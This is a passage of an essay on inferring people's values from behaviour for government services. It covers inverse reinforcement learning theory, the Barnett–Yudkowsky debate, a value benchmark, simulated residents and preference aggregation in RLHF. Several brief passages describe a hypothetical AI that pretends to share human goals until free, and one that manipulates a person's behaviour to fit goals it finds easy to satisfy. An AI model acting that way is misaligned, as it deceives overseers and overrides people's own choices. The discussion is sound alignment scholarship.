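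Rawat and Rust describe the general form of this problem. An observer can infer from behaviour only the differences in value between the options open to a person at each point, and so can shift rewards between earlier and later steps without changing any prediction in the same environment. The alternative sets of rewards lead to different predictions only when the environment changes, which is when a government would want to use them.

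One remedy is to change the environment on purpose. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and others that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. The city could offer automatic booking in one district and see who still phones. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person turns goals into choices.

### Three accounts of one official

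Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when an observer has to learn both a person's goals and how she turns them into actions from her behaviour. They represent her goals as a reward function and call whatever turns them into actions her *planner*, which includes all her skill, bad habits and biases. Together, the planner and reward function must produce what she does. They also assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so a lack of data can't be the problem.

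Suppose an official who decides applications for home nursing approves people who live alone and refuses people with family nearby. *R* stands for the goal of getting help to people who have nobody else.

| Account | How she decides | What she wants | What a system serving her goals would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the best way to reach her goals | *R* | Look for isolated people who haven't applied |
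| Anti-rational | Picks the worst way to reach her goals | The opposite, −*R* | Move nurses to people who have family nearby |
| Habit | Follows a fixed rule regardless of goals | Nothing | Nothing, since she has no goals to serve |

The accounts predict the same decision on every application she will ever see, so another thousand cases wouldn't help the observer choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. Their proof, which they call trivial, is that for any goals there is a planner that ignores them and still produces the observed behaviour.

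Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and others, they show that a system with no assumptions about the planner can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, the person might have goals under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Even ordinary behaviour can be consistent with opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the odds that his hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is sensible on either account, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

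In real life we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. This would usually work, but only because we already assume a lot about her, for example that she wants the same thing in every hand. We might also examine her brain activity to see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face. But then someone has to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, which is again a problem of interpretation.

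### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the anti-rational official.

An account's complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting one minus sign in front of the goals, *R*, and another in front of the planner turns the rational account into the anti-rational one. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the goals are *R* or −*R*.

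The habit account does even better, because it is close to the minimum length. Any complete account of the official has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and the habit account adds little to that description.

A sensible account of a person's behaviour would probably be longer than one that doesn't separate her goals from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to give the size of this effect for each product, and behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake.

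This last step is offered as a conjecture, supported by an argument but not a proof. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Even if the conjecture is false, the tie between *R* and −*R* remains, which is enough to make simplicity an unsafe guide for a system that will act on the answer.

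*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers a version of the habit account. It argues that people learn from their society what is appropriate to do, and that acting rationally is itself one of these learned norms. The paper claims that this theory can explain everything that preferences explain without assuming that people have a built-in mechanism for maximising utility, so Occam's razor favours it. The theory still allows that people have preferences, which experience and society shape, but it shows how favouring simpler explanations can lead away from attributing fixed goals to people.

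### When the model of the chooser is slightly wrong

A city could respond by assuming a model of how residents choose and hoping that it is nearly right, but it will not be exactly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

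*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much an observer's small mistakes about a person can distort the goals it infers. It measures the distance between two sets of goals on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all plans of action in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are roughly unrelated. A wrong value for the rationality parameter β does no harm by this measure, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the observer is even slightly wrong about how fast the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to, the inferred goals are not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true ones.

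For example, suppose a patient values next year at 0.96 of this year, but the observer assumes 0.95. The observer might add to her true goals a gain of 1,000 points for registering with a clinic and a loss of 1,052.6 points a year later, whatever she does then. At a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is worth 1,000 points today, so the gain and loss cancel and the observer can't rule them out. At her real discount factor of 0.96, the loss is worth about 1,010.5 points, so together they make registering look worse by 10.5 points. If registering is worth 5 points to her, a system that adopted these goals and planned with the right discount factor would keep her from registering. The discount factor was off by only 0.01, but the observer could have picked a cancelling gain and loss of any size.

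No reasonable observer would attribute these goals to a patient, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single pair of strange goals can be enough to break the guarantee. They suggest that restricting the goals the observer considers may avoid some of the bad results, provided the true goals aren't excluded. The observer therefore needs to know something about what people want before starting the inference.

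Skalse and Abate prove that, with the noisy-choice model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can lead to inferred goals that are almost the reverse of the true ones. A patient who barely prefers Mill Road books almost exactly like one who barely prefers Station, so a few unusual weeks can make one look like the other. Neither patient would mind much about being sent to the wrong clinic, but the error matters more if a system goes on to pursue the inferred goals hard.

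### People who discount the future unevenly

Most of this work assumes that each extra year of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same fraction. Experiments suggest that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. In this model, a reward *t* years away has weight 1/(1 + *kt*), which falls steeply at first and then levels off, so people can change their minds as an event gets closer.

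Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With *k* = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. What she does depends on how she handles the conflict:

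- A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* person expects to exercise, buys the membership and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* person sees that she would go home and doesn't buy it.

They all have the same goals and discount the future in the same way. An observer who assumed a constant discount rate might conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about her health.

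Skalse and Abate show that even the right model doesn't fully fix this. Suppose the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and how she handles the conflict, and can watch her for ever. In nearly every environment where the sequence of decisions eventually ends, her behaviour still fits goals that would lead someone with a steady discount rate to different plans, unless that rate happens to match hers over the first step. So a health service that wanted to plan for her as if she weren't impatient couldn't work out the plan from her behaviour alone. It would also first have to decide that her impatience was a mistake and not part of what she values, which is the same judgement Kleinberg and colleagues made when they sided with the reflective self.

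### Biases that reveal goals

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an observer can infer values better from irrational behaviour than from rational, if the observer knows what kind of irrationality to expect.

Researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, noisy in their choices or biased in other ways, and placed them in 20 small random environments. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible sets of goals. An algorithm that was given the person's bias then calculated from the person's behaviour how probable each set was. For every type of bias except one, which concerned how people perceive gains and losses, the true goals were easier to identify at some strength of bias than with a perfectly rational person.

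A rational person may do the same thing whatever her goals. In a driving simulation, drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed had to merge into traffic. Those who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so an observer learned almost nothing about which of four sets of goals they had. Among those who planned only three steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the drivers' goals.

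In the same way, a patient who always books Mill Road shows that she prefers it but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar limit for people who are still finding out what suits them. If the observer assumes only that they eventually do about as well as they could have done, their behaviour in general reveals only their favourite option in each situation. An observer who makes stronger assumptions about their mistakes, such as those in the noisy-choice model, can learn more.

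When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as merely noisy, the results could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than the noisy-choice model. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that tiny errors can ruin an inference, because they looked for the worst case among all possible goals, including that of the patient with her 1,000-point extra, while Chan and colleagues' simulations averaged over a short list of ordinary goals.

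The simulations show that irrationality doesn't have to hide people's goals, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer was told what the bias was. Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't use real people because they would have needed to know their subjects' true goals to check an inference, and any way of finding these out would have relied on assumptions about the subjects' biases.

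### The assumptions people share

Anyone who watched the official at work would immediately dismiss the anti-rational account. People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree, which raises the question of whether the proofs contain an error.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the proofs also apply to human observers, so people who agree must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people usually do things that help them get what they want. This is enough to rule out the anti-rational official, but the observer couldn't have learned it from her decisions.

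Researchers who take this approach accept the proofs and supply the assumptions that the proofs show are needed. The approach may still work very well. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind people's choices, with sensible estimates of uncertainty, by assuming a mathematical model of how people choose. The result depends on how accurate that model is, but it suggests that a machine with reasonable assumptions could do some of what people do when they infer each other's motives.

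The assumptions might instead come from science. Many biases may be efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited time, in the surroundings where it evolved, and an observer who understood this could work out how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false. For example, couples use contraception to avoid having children, but an observer who made this assumption would treat it as a mistake.

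A harder problem for a government is that people only partly share the assumptions they use to interpret each other's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a patient misses three appointments, one official may infer that she doesn't much want treatment, and another that her employer won't give her time off. By building either assumption into a system, its designers decide whether she keeps her place on the waiting list.

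### Asking people

The obvious alternative to inferring a person's values from her behaviour is to ask her. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) explains what asking can add. If two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person's past but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records must fail at least half the time in one of those worlds. More records of the same sort won't help. A reliable statement of her preferences can settle which world is the real one, as can a deliberate experiment or a well-founded reason to rule out one of them.

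Asking people directly is a good way to resolve the ambiguity in the booking records. The patient who phones the clinic can say whether she enjoys the chat, and the city will then know how automatic booking would affect her.

Asking the official what she wants doesn't get round Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because speaking is also behaviour. Suppose she says that she wants to help lonely people. On the rational account, she is telling the truth. On the anti-rational account, she is saying the opposite of what she wants, as she always would. On the habit account, she is saying what officials say. To learn from her words, the observer has to assume that she mostly means what she says and mostly knows what she wants. These are normative assumptions, but they are much weaker and more widely accepted than a full theory of how people make decisions, and a city can hardly run a consultation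 without them.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Edelman and colleagues argue that the choice of questions isn't neutral either. Still, a resident can object to a bad question or explain an odd answer, and she has no such chance when a system interprets her bookings without telling her.

### When a rough answer is enough

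This may not matter much if the inferred goals only have to be good enough for the job. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and their recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Nobody proved that these were the travellers' true goals, but the system recommends routes on the same kinds of roads people were already using, and a driver who dislikes a route can take another.

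A rough estimate of someone's values is more dangerous when a system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that is almost sure of a person's goals but gives a small chance to other goals that would be very easy to satisfy if she acted differently. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 points by her likely goals. Pushing her into the new behaviour is worth nothing by those goals but 2,000 points by the others, which have a 1% chance of being hers. The expected value of pushing her is 20 points, so the system pushes. Afterwards her behaviour fits the new goals, and an observer who assumed she was still choosing freely would conclude that she had wanted this all along. A mild version of this already happens when a company shows people manipulative advertisements and takes their purchases as proof that they like the product.

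Governments also use inferred preferences to choose policies. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and it has changed the tax too little for past changes to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and others, who inferred Danes' preferences from how they bought and traded cars and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more money from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

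Some predictions of this kind are the same under every set of goals that fits the data, so for these a rough answer avoids the problem that the proofs describe. Others depend on what the economist assumed to pick one set of goals, and Rawat and Rust warn that this can happen to estimates of welfare as well as to forecasts of behaviour. If Denmark changed its taxes, officials could check the forecasts of behaviour by counting cars and measuring emissions, but to check whether Danes were better off, they would have to ask them or infer it from what they bought next.

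## What language models learn about human values

Inferring a person's goals from her behaviour requires some assumptions about people, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply them. Language models might supply these assumptions, because developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people want and how they judge each other. If an official tells a language model that a patient has missed three appointments, the model can suggest that her employer may not give her time off, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to consider employers.

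### Values learned from text

In an old essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building. He wanted her alive and unhurt, but he specified only distance. To make the wish safe, he would have had to specify many other things he cared about.

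Matthew Barnett thinks language models have made this problem look much easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean, even when they phrase it badly. Nobody had to specify, for example, that a mother rescued from a burning building should come out unharmed.

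Barnett emphasises that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. This is a more specific claim than that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them perfectly and still be useless because it lied about them or said nothing. He expected later models, which would also handle images and other media, to answer about as well as people. With a model like that, the city's budget system wouldn't need a written definition of dignity. Before cutting appointments from ten minutes to seven, it could send the model a description of the change and get back an account of what patients would lose.

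Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, made a related argument a year earlier in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which challenges Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. She points out that human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the faces she had seen from one such generator were oddly shaped. An adult writing down human values from memory may forget the dislike of repetition, which one of Yudkowsky's imagined minds lacked, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. Grace suspects that people worried about this kind of mistake because in 2009 writing values down seemed closer to the plan for giving them to AI.

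She adds that a system's values may not have to match ours exactly. People differ from each other even after reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A system whose values fell within that range would be no worse to live under, on average, than a human stranger. She thinks training could get this close, unless it accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our goals until it is free to pursue its own. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

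The comparison with faces is a good answer to the worry that a learning system will miss something obvious, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that people can't see. The makers of an image generator can see at a glance that a face has no nose, but nobody can tell that quickly that a ten-year health budget leaves out something patients will badly need.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett in the comments that he had never expected a very intelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the hard part was always getting human values into a system's preferences, rather than into its predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if the machine could work but would do little to make it possible. He thought the complexity of value matters because it means a large and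 intricate set of values has to get into the system's preferences, which leaves more room for error.

Barnett had already agreed that knowing human values is different from caring about them, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to describe two hard problems: stating a goal that captures what we want, and getting a system to pursue it. He cited a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go, because Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about. If stating the goal was half the difficulty, a model that can tell Mickey what he left out should make us more hopeful.

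One commenter summed up this hope as a very short program that tells a powerful system to ask GPT what is good. Another objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve much of the problem. GPT seems more useful to me than this objection suggests, but the objector is right that having someone to ask doesn't make a system follow the advice.

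Unlike a stranger on the phone, who knows nothing about the case, a language model can be given the whole case file every time and can answer ten thousand questions a day.

The commenters also disagreed about how to tell whether a system cares. One asked what evidence shows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another said that for GPT-4, predicting a helpful answer and giving one are basically the same. A third, who sides with Yudkowsky, granted that current models do care about our preferences but said the hard part is making powerful systems care robustly. He meant that they should have no competing goals, and that their concern should carry over correctly to new situations and survive a large increase in optimisation pressure. He would become more hopeful if developers could make models that users can't talk out of their rules, without relying on extra filters.

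This last version of the dispute is the most useful for a government because officials can test it. They can check whether a budget system still protects listening time when someone offers it a clever argument for cutting that time, or when it gains the power to close clinics, even though they can't look inside the system for concern about patients.

Both sides have conceded points. Barnett accepts that nobody has fully solved how to specify values, and that getting a system to adopt them is also unsolved. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people in general science, and that this had changed some of their views. The timing matters because people can use a model's grasp of values to train and check other systems only while they can still correct those systems.

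### Searching for the best-scoring plan

Even a system that faithfully pursues whatever a language model rates most highly could go wrong. The model might judge ordinary plans well but still overrate some bad ones, and a search for the highest-rated plan could find them.

A model could judge 999 plans in 1,000 correctly but rate the remaining one, a terrible plan, above every good plan. If officials draft ten unrelated plans and pick the one the model rates highest, there is about a 1% chance that they pick a terrible one. If a system generates 10,000 plans and uses the same model to choose, it will almost certainly pick a terrible one, because about ten of the plans will be terrible and the chance that none are is less than 1 in 20,000.

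The comparison with faces also fails here. An image generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that a face detector rates highest, which might not look like a face at all. Similar failures occur when developers train a system too hard against a reward model.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require better moral judgement from a machine than from a person, and he argues that Yudkowsky did not set that standard in his early essays. This seems right for a system that advises a council or decides cases under the council's rules, since people with ordinary judgement do both jobs now. A system that chooses among thousands of plans needs a judge that rarely gives a bad plan the top rating, and an average person might not be reliable enough for that either.

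### The Deep Value Benchmark

Barnett's evidence was mostly his own experience of talking to GPT-4. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of a narrower ability, identifying the value behind a person's choices.

They give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when she has to wait longer. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has understood her preference will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the surface pattern will recommend family doctors, even brusque ones.

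To build the test, the researchers used eleven "deep values". Six came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, such as justice, honesty and not harming others, and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. They paired these with 20 kinds of "shallow preference", such as whether an AI assistant uses formal or informal address. Each question then had two stages:

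- The model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI assistants. The user always chose the assistant with one value and one shallow feature, say avoiding harm and giving frequent updates, over an assistant with a different value and the opposite feature, say correcting past errors and giving few updates.
- The researchers then swapped the features. The model had to predict whether the user would choose the assistant that avoided harm and gave few updates, or the one that corrected errors and gave frequent updates.

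The score is the share of questions on which the model followed the value. The researchers made 400 such combinations across eight areas, including healthcare, law and finance. They asked ten test questions for each combination at each number of examples, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the average score was 0.30. Choosing at random would have scored 0.5, so on average the models favoured the shallow feature, by more than two to one.

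| Model | Standard question | Told to follow values | Short reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

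Larger models did no better. In five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model of the same family, the smaller one scored higher in three, and the average gap was only 0.07. When the researchers told the models to rely on the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences, the average score rose to 0.33. When they asked for a rationale of about 50 words before the answer, it fell to 0.25, apparently because the rationales often focused on the shallow features.

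The value at stake made more difference. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, which here meant considering everyone's welfare, 42% of the time. They did worst on honesty and self-improvement. They were more likely to follow values they rated as uncommon and distinctive, though Ashkinaze and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

The researchers also checked their materials with people recruited online. Raters mostly agreed about which items were deep values and which were shallow preferences. When participants learned which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. They also correctly matched options to the pairings of value and feature they expressed in 98% of 210 trials.

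### Whether the models were wrong

A low score looks like a failure to understand people, but on the standard question it isn't clear that the models made a mistake. In the examples, the value and the feature predicted every choice equally well. Bayes' rule shows what an observer can learn from them:

$$\frac{P(\text{value} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{feature})} \times \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{value})}{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{feature})}$$

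The last fraction equals 1, because a user who goes by the value and a user who goes by the feature would make the same choices. The examples were deliberately underdetermined in this way, so an observer who started out thinking that 70% of such users go by the feature should still think so after five examples or forty. The models behaved much like this, scoring 0.31 with five examples and 0.30 with twenty or forty.

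The standard question therefore measures the models' assumptions about people before they saw the examples. The benchmark doesn't measure how real people choose AI assistants, so it can't show whether those assumptions are wrong. In one published example, a user chooses between two legal software options. One tries to prevent problems and sends regular updates, while the other finds and fixes past mistakes and sends few updates. Both sound careful, and a busy lawyer might well care more about how often the software interrupts her than about whether it prevents mistakes or fixes them. She might also care about both, in which case either prediction would be reasonable.

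Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that following the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They report no human score on the same test. The human checks show that people can recognise a value once someone has named it, which is easier than finding it unaided in a list of choices.

The result with explicit instructions is harder to explain away, because the researchers had told the models to follow values wherever the two conflicted. The right answer was no longer ambiguous, but the models still chose it only a third of the time. When given the same tasks as the human participants, with the values named, the models scored 95% and 99%. They evidently understood the values and could apply them, but didn't identify them from the choices on their own. The researchers didn't try combining the instruction with reasoning, which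 might have helped more than either alone.

So we can accept both the benchmark and much of what Barnett says about GPT-4. A model can give sensible answers about what is good and still misjudge a particular person's values from her choices. If the city wants a language model to take account of a patient's values, asking her about them and giving the model her answers will probably work better than giving it a list of her bookings.

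The models also learned only from the examples in the prompt. Training a model on a large body of choices, in which values and features don't always go together, might teach it to separate them. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect pairing of values and features in their examples as a worst case. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so the scores may not hold for later ones. Still, an agency that buys an existing model and gives it each resident's file would use it much as the benchmark does.

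### Simulated residents

A council that wants to know what its residents think as a whole could ask a language model to answer as each resident would, instead of surveying them. Researchers call such a simulation a *digital twin* when it is based on a particular person's interviews or earlier answers.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Julia Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on simulated people, which scholars have used to study vaccine hesitancy and to try out economic experiments before running them on humans. It concludes that language models are well suited to estimating averages, social norms and the effects of a change on a group. Models can sometimes predict the results of experiments better than human forecasters. They are worse at capturing how specific groups, especially marginalised ones, behave in specific circumstances.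 Simulated people tend to be too alike and can become caricatures.

An example shows how these strengths and weaknesses are connected. Suppose 1,000 residents say whether they would rather book appointments online or by phone. Simulator A gives every resident the most common answer for their age group. Simulator B assigns answers at random within each age group, in the same proportions as the real answers.

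| | Under 75 (900 people) | 75 and over (100 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really prefer online booking | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Prefer it according to A | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Residents A gets right | 630 | 80 | 710 |
| Prefer it according to B | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Residents B gets right, on average | 522 | 68 | 590 |

Simulator A is right about 71% of individuals but badly overstates the demand for online booking. It also treats everyone in an age group as having the same preference, so it misses the 20 older residents who like booking online and the 270 younger ones who would rather phone. Simulator B gets every average exactly right but is wrong about 41% of individuals. A council should prefer B for deciding how many phone operators to hire and A for choosing a booking method for each resident, though asking each resident would be better still.

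Overall accuracy can also hide errors about a minority. A simulator that answered "online" for everybody would be right about 650 residents, more than B, but wrong about 80 of the 100 oldest. If the council then closed the phone line, the people the simulator had misjudged would lose the most.

People don't always give the same answer twice, which makes a simulator's accuracy harder to interpret. If residents repeated their own answers only 80% of the time, a simulator that matched 64% of their answers would do 80% as well as the residents themselves. Dividing by the residents' own consistency is reasonable, since nobody could expect a simulator to predict answers that people give almost at random, but 36% of its predictions would still be wrong.

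### Situations nobody has faced

Surveys and interviews record what people think about things they have already experienced or can easily imagine, but a government often needs to know what people will value after it makes a change. Simulators that fit every past answer equally well may predict different reactions to a service that doesn't exist yet. Inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem.

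Julia Barnett and colleagues use language models to explore futures of this kind. They started with short stories that GPT-4 had written about harms from AI in the media about five years from now, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A language model rewrites each story as if a given set of measures were in force. Another model, which the researchers had fitted to ratings from members of the public, scores how severe the harm now is and how many people it affects. An algorithm then searches for combinations that do well on the following sum:

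$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

*M* is the fall in harm according to the model's scores, *C* is the cost as the researchers judged it, and *D* is how strongly members of the public had supported the measures. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The search picked only a few cheap and popular measures when the researchers weighted all three parts equally, and many more when they put more weight on reducing harm.

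The human ratings tie this method to what people say they care about, and the council can see and argue about the weights. But nobody has lived in the futures that the model rates. If the first model writes a story in which a weak law works very well, the second may record a large fall in harm. The researchers discard stories that seem implausible, but they rely on a model to judge this too, and it removed fewer than one in a thousand. The algorithm then searches for the highest-scoring combinations, so it may favour those that happened to get a flattering story.

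Julia Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived harm, not actual harm. They want policymakers to treat the results as a starting point for discussion and test promising measures by other means. They also say simulations should never replace decision-makers.

Checking simulated answers against real people's answers works well when those people already have a view. In the district that has never had home nursing, a simulator could perfectly predict how residents would answer a survey today without helping the city predict what they would say after a few months of visits from a nurse.

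## Combining many people's values into one objective

Even if the city solved all of these problems and knew exactly what every resident values, including how each would feel about services nobody has tried yet, it would still have one health budget and thousands of residents who disagree about how to spend it. A system that divides the money needs a single objective, so somebody has to choose a rule for combining the residents' values, and reasonable rules can produce different budgets for the same residents.

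### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is the obvious rule, and it works well when there are only two options. With three, it can go round in circles. Suppose the city can afford to expand one service, and its residents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinics | Home nursing | Ambulances |
| Centre | Home nursing | Ambulances | Clinics |
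| South | Ambulances | Clinics | Home nursing |

Two-thirds of residents prefer clinics to home nursing, two-thirds prefer home nursing to ambulances, and two-thirds prefer ambulances to clinics. Whichever service the city expands, there is another that most residents would have preferred.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and set some modest-looking conditions:

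- The rule must give a complete ranking without circles, whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers clinics to ambulances, the group must too.
- Whether the group puts clinics above ambulances must depend only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of home nursing.
- There must be no single person whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all of these conditions. Knowing the residents better doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the rule is given everyone's true ranking.

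A city can still choose sensibly. If the only question is how much to spend on ambulances, and each resident likes a figure less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting produces no cycles and the middle resident's favourite figure wins. But budgets that trade waiting times against dignity and ambulances can't be placed along a single line. Some voting rules give up the third condition instead, so opinions about home nursing can change the choice between clinics and ambulances. The other way out is to take into account how much each resident cares, which rankings leave out.

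### Weighing one person's gain against another's

The gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern used can measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another, but only on that person's own scale. Suppose longer appointments score 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben, while shorter waits score 0.4 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben. If we add the scores, longer appointments have the higher total, 1 to 0.9. If we first double all of Ben's scores, shorter waits have the higher total, 1.4 to 1. Ben's preferences haven't changed, because he would accept the same gambles on either scale.

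The city could score each person's outcomes from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. This would give a man choosing between two convenient clinics as much weight as a woman who might lose her dialysis, even though the scale looks neutral. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under some standard assumptions about rational choice, a group that respects its members' unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but his theorem doesn't determine the weights.

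People routinely compare one person's gains and losses with another's. A triage nurse does it whenever she decides who can wait, and few people think her comparison is meaningless. But she is judging how much each patient needs care, and she couldn't have worked that out from their preferences.

Governments make such judgements too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States allocated kidneys for transplant in the early 2000s. The system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it accounted for medical urgency. A formula that weighs ten variables replaced it after many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the change, but the process took 20 years.

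Adding up how strongly people say they prefer each option also rewards exaggeration. If Ben learns that the city sums residents' scores, he has a reason to overstate how much he dislikes waiting.

### The voting rule inside preference training

AI developers already combine people's values when they train a system by RLHF, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. They pool many people's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule this procedure follows when people's comparisons depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who is making them.

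"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that a reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. Suppose 60 people rank three chatbot replies A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although A would beat either B or C by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote.

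To see why, consider what training does. It gives each reply one score, and predicts from the difference between two scores how often people will choose one reply over the other. It then adjusts the scores until each reply's average predicted win rate matches its real one. Here are the results for the example, assuming that people compare every pair equally often:

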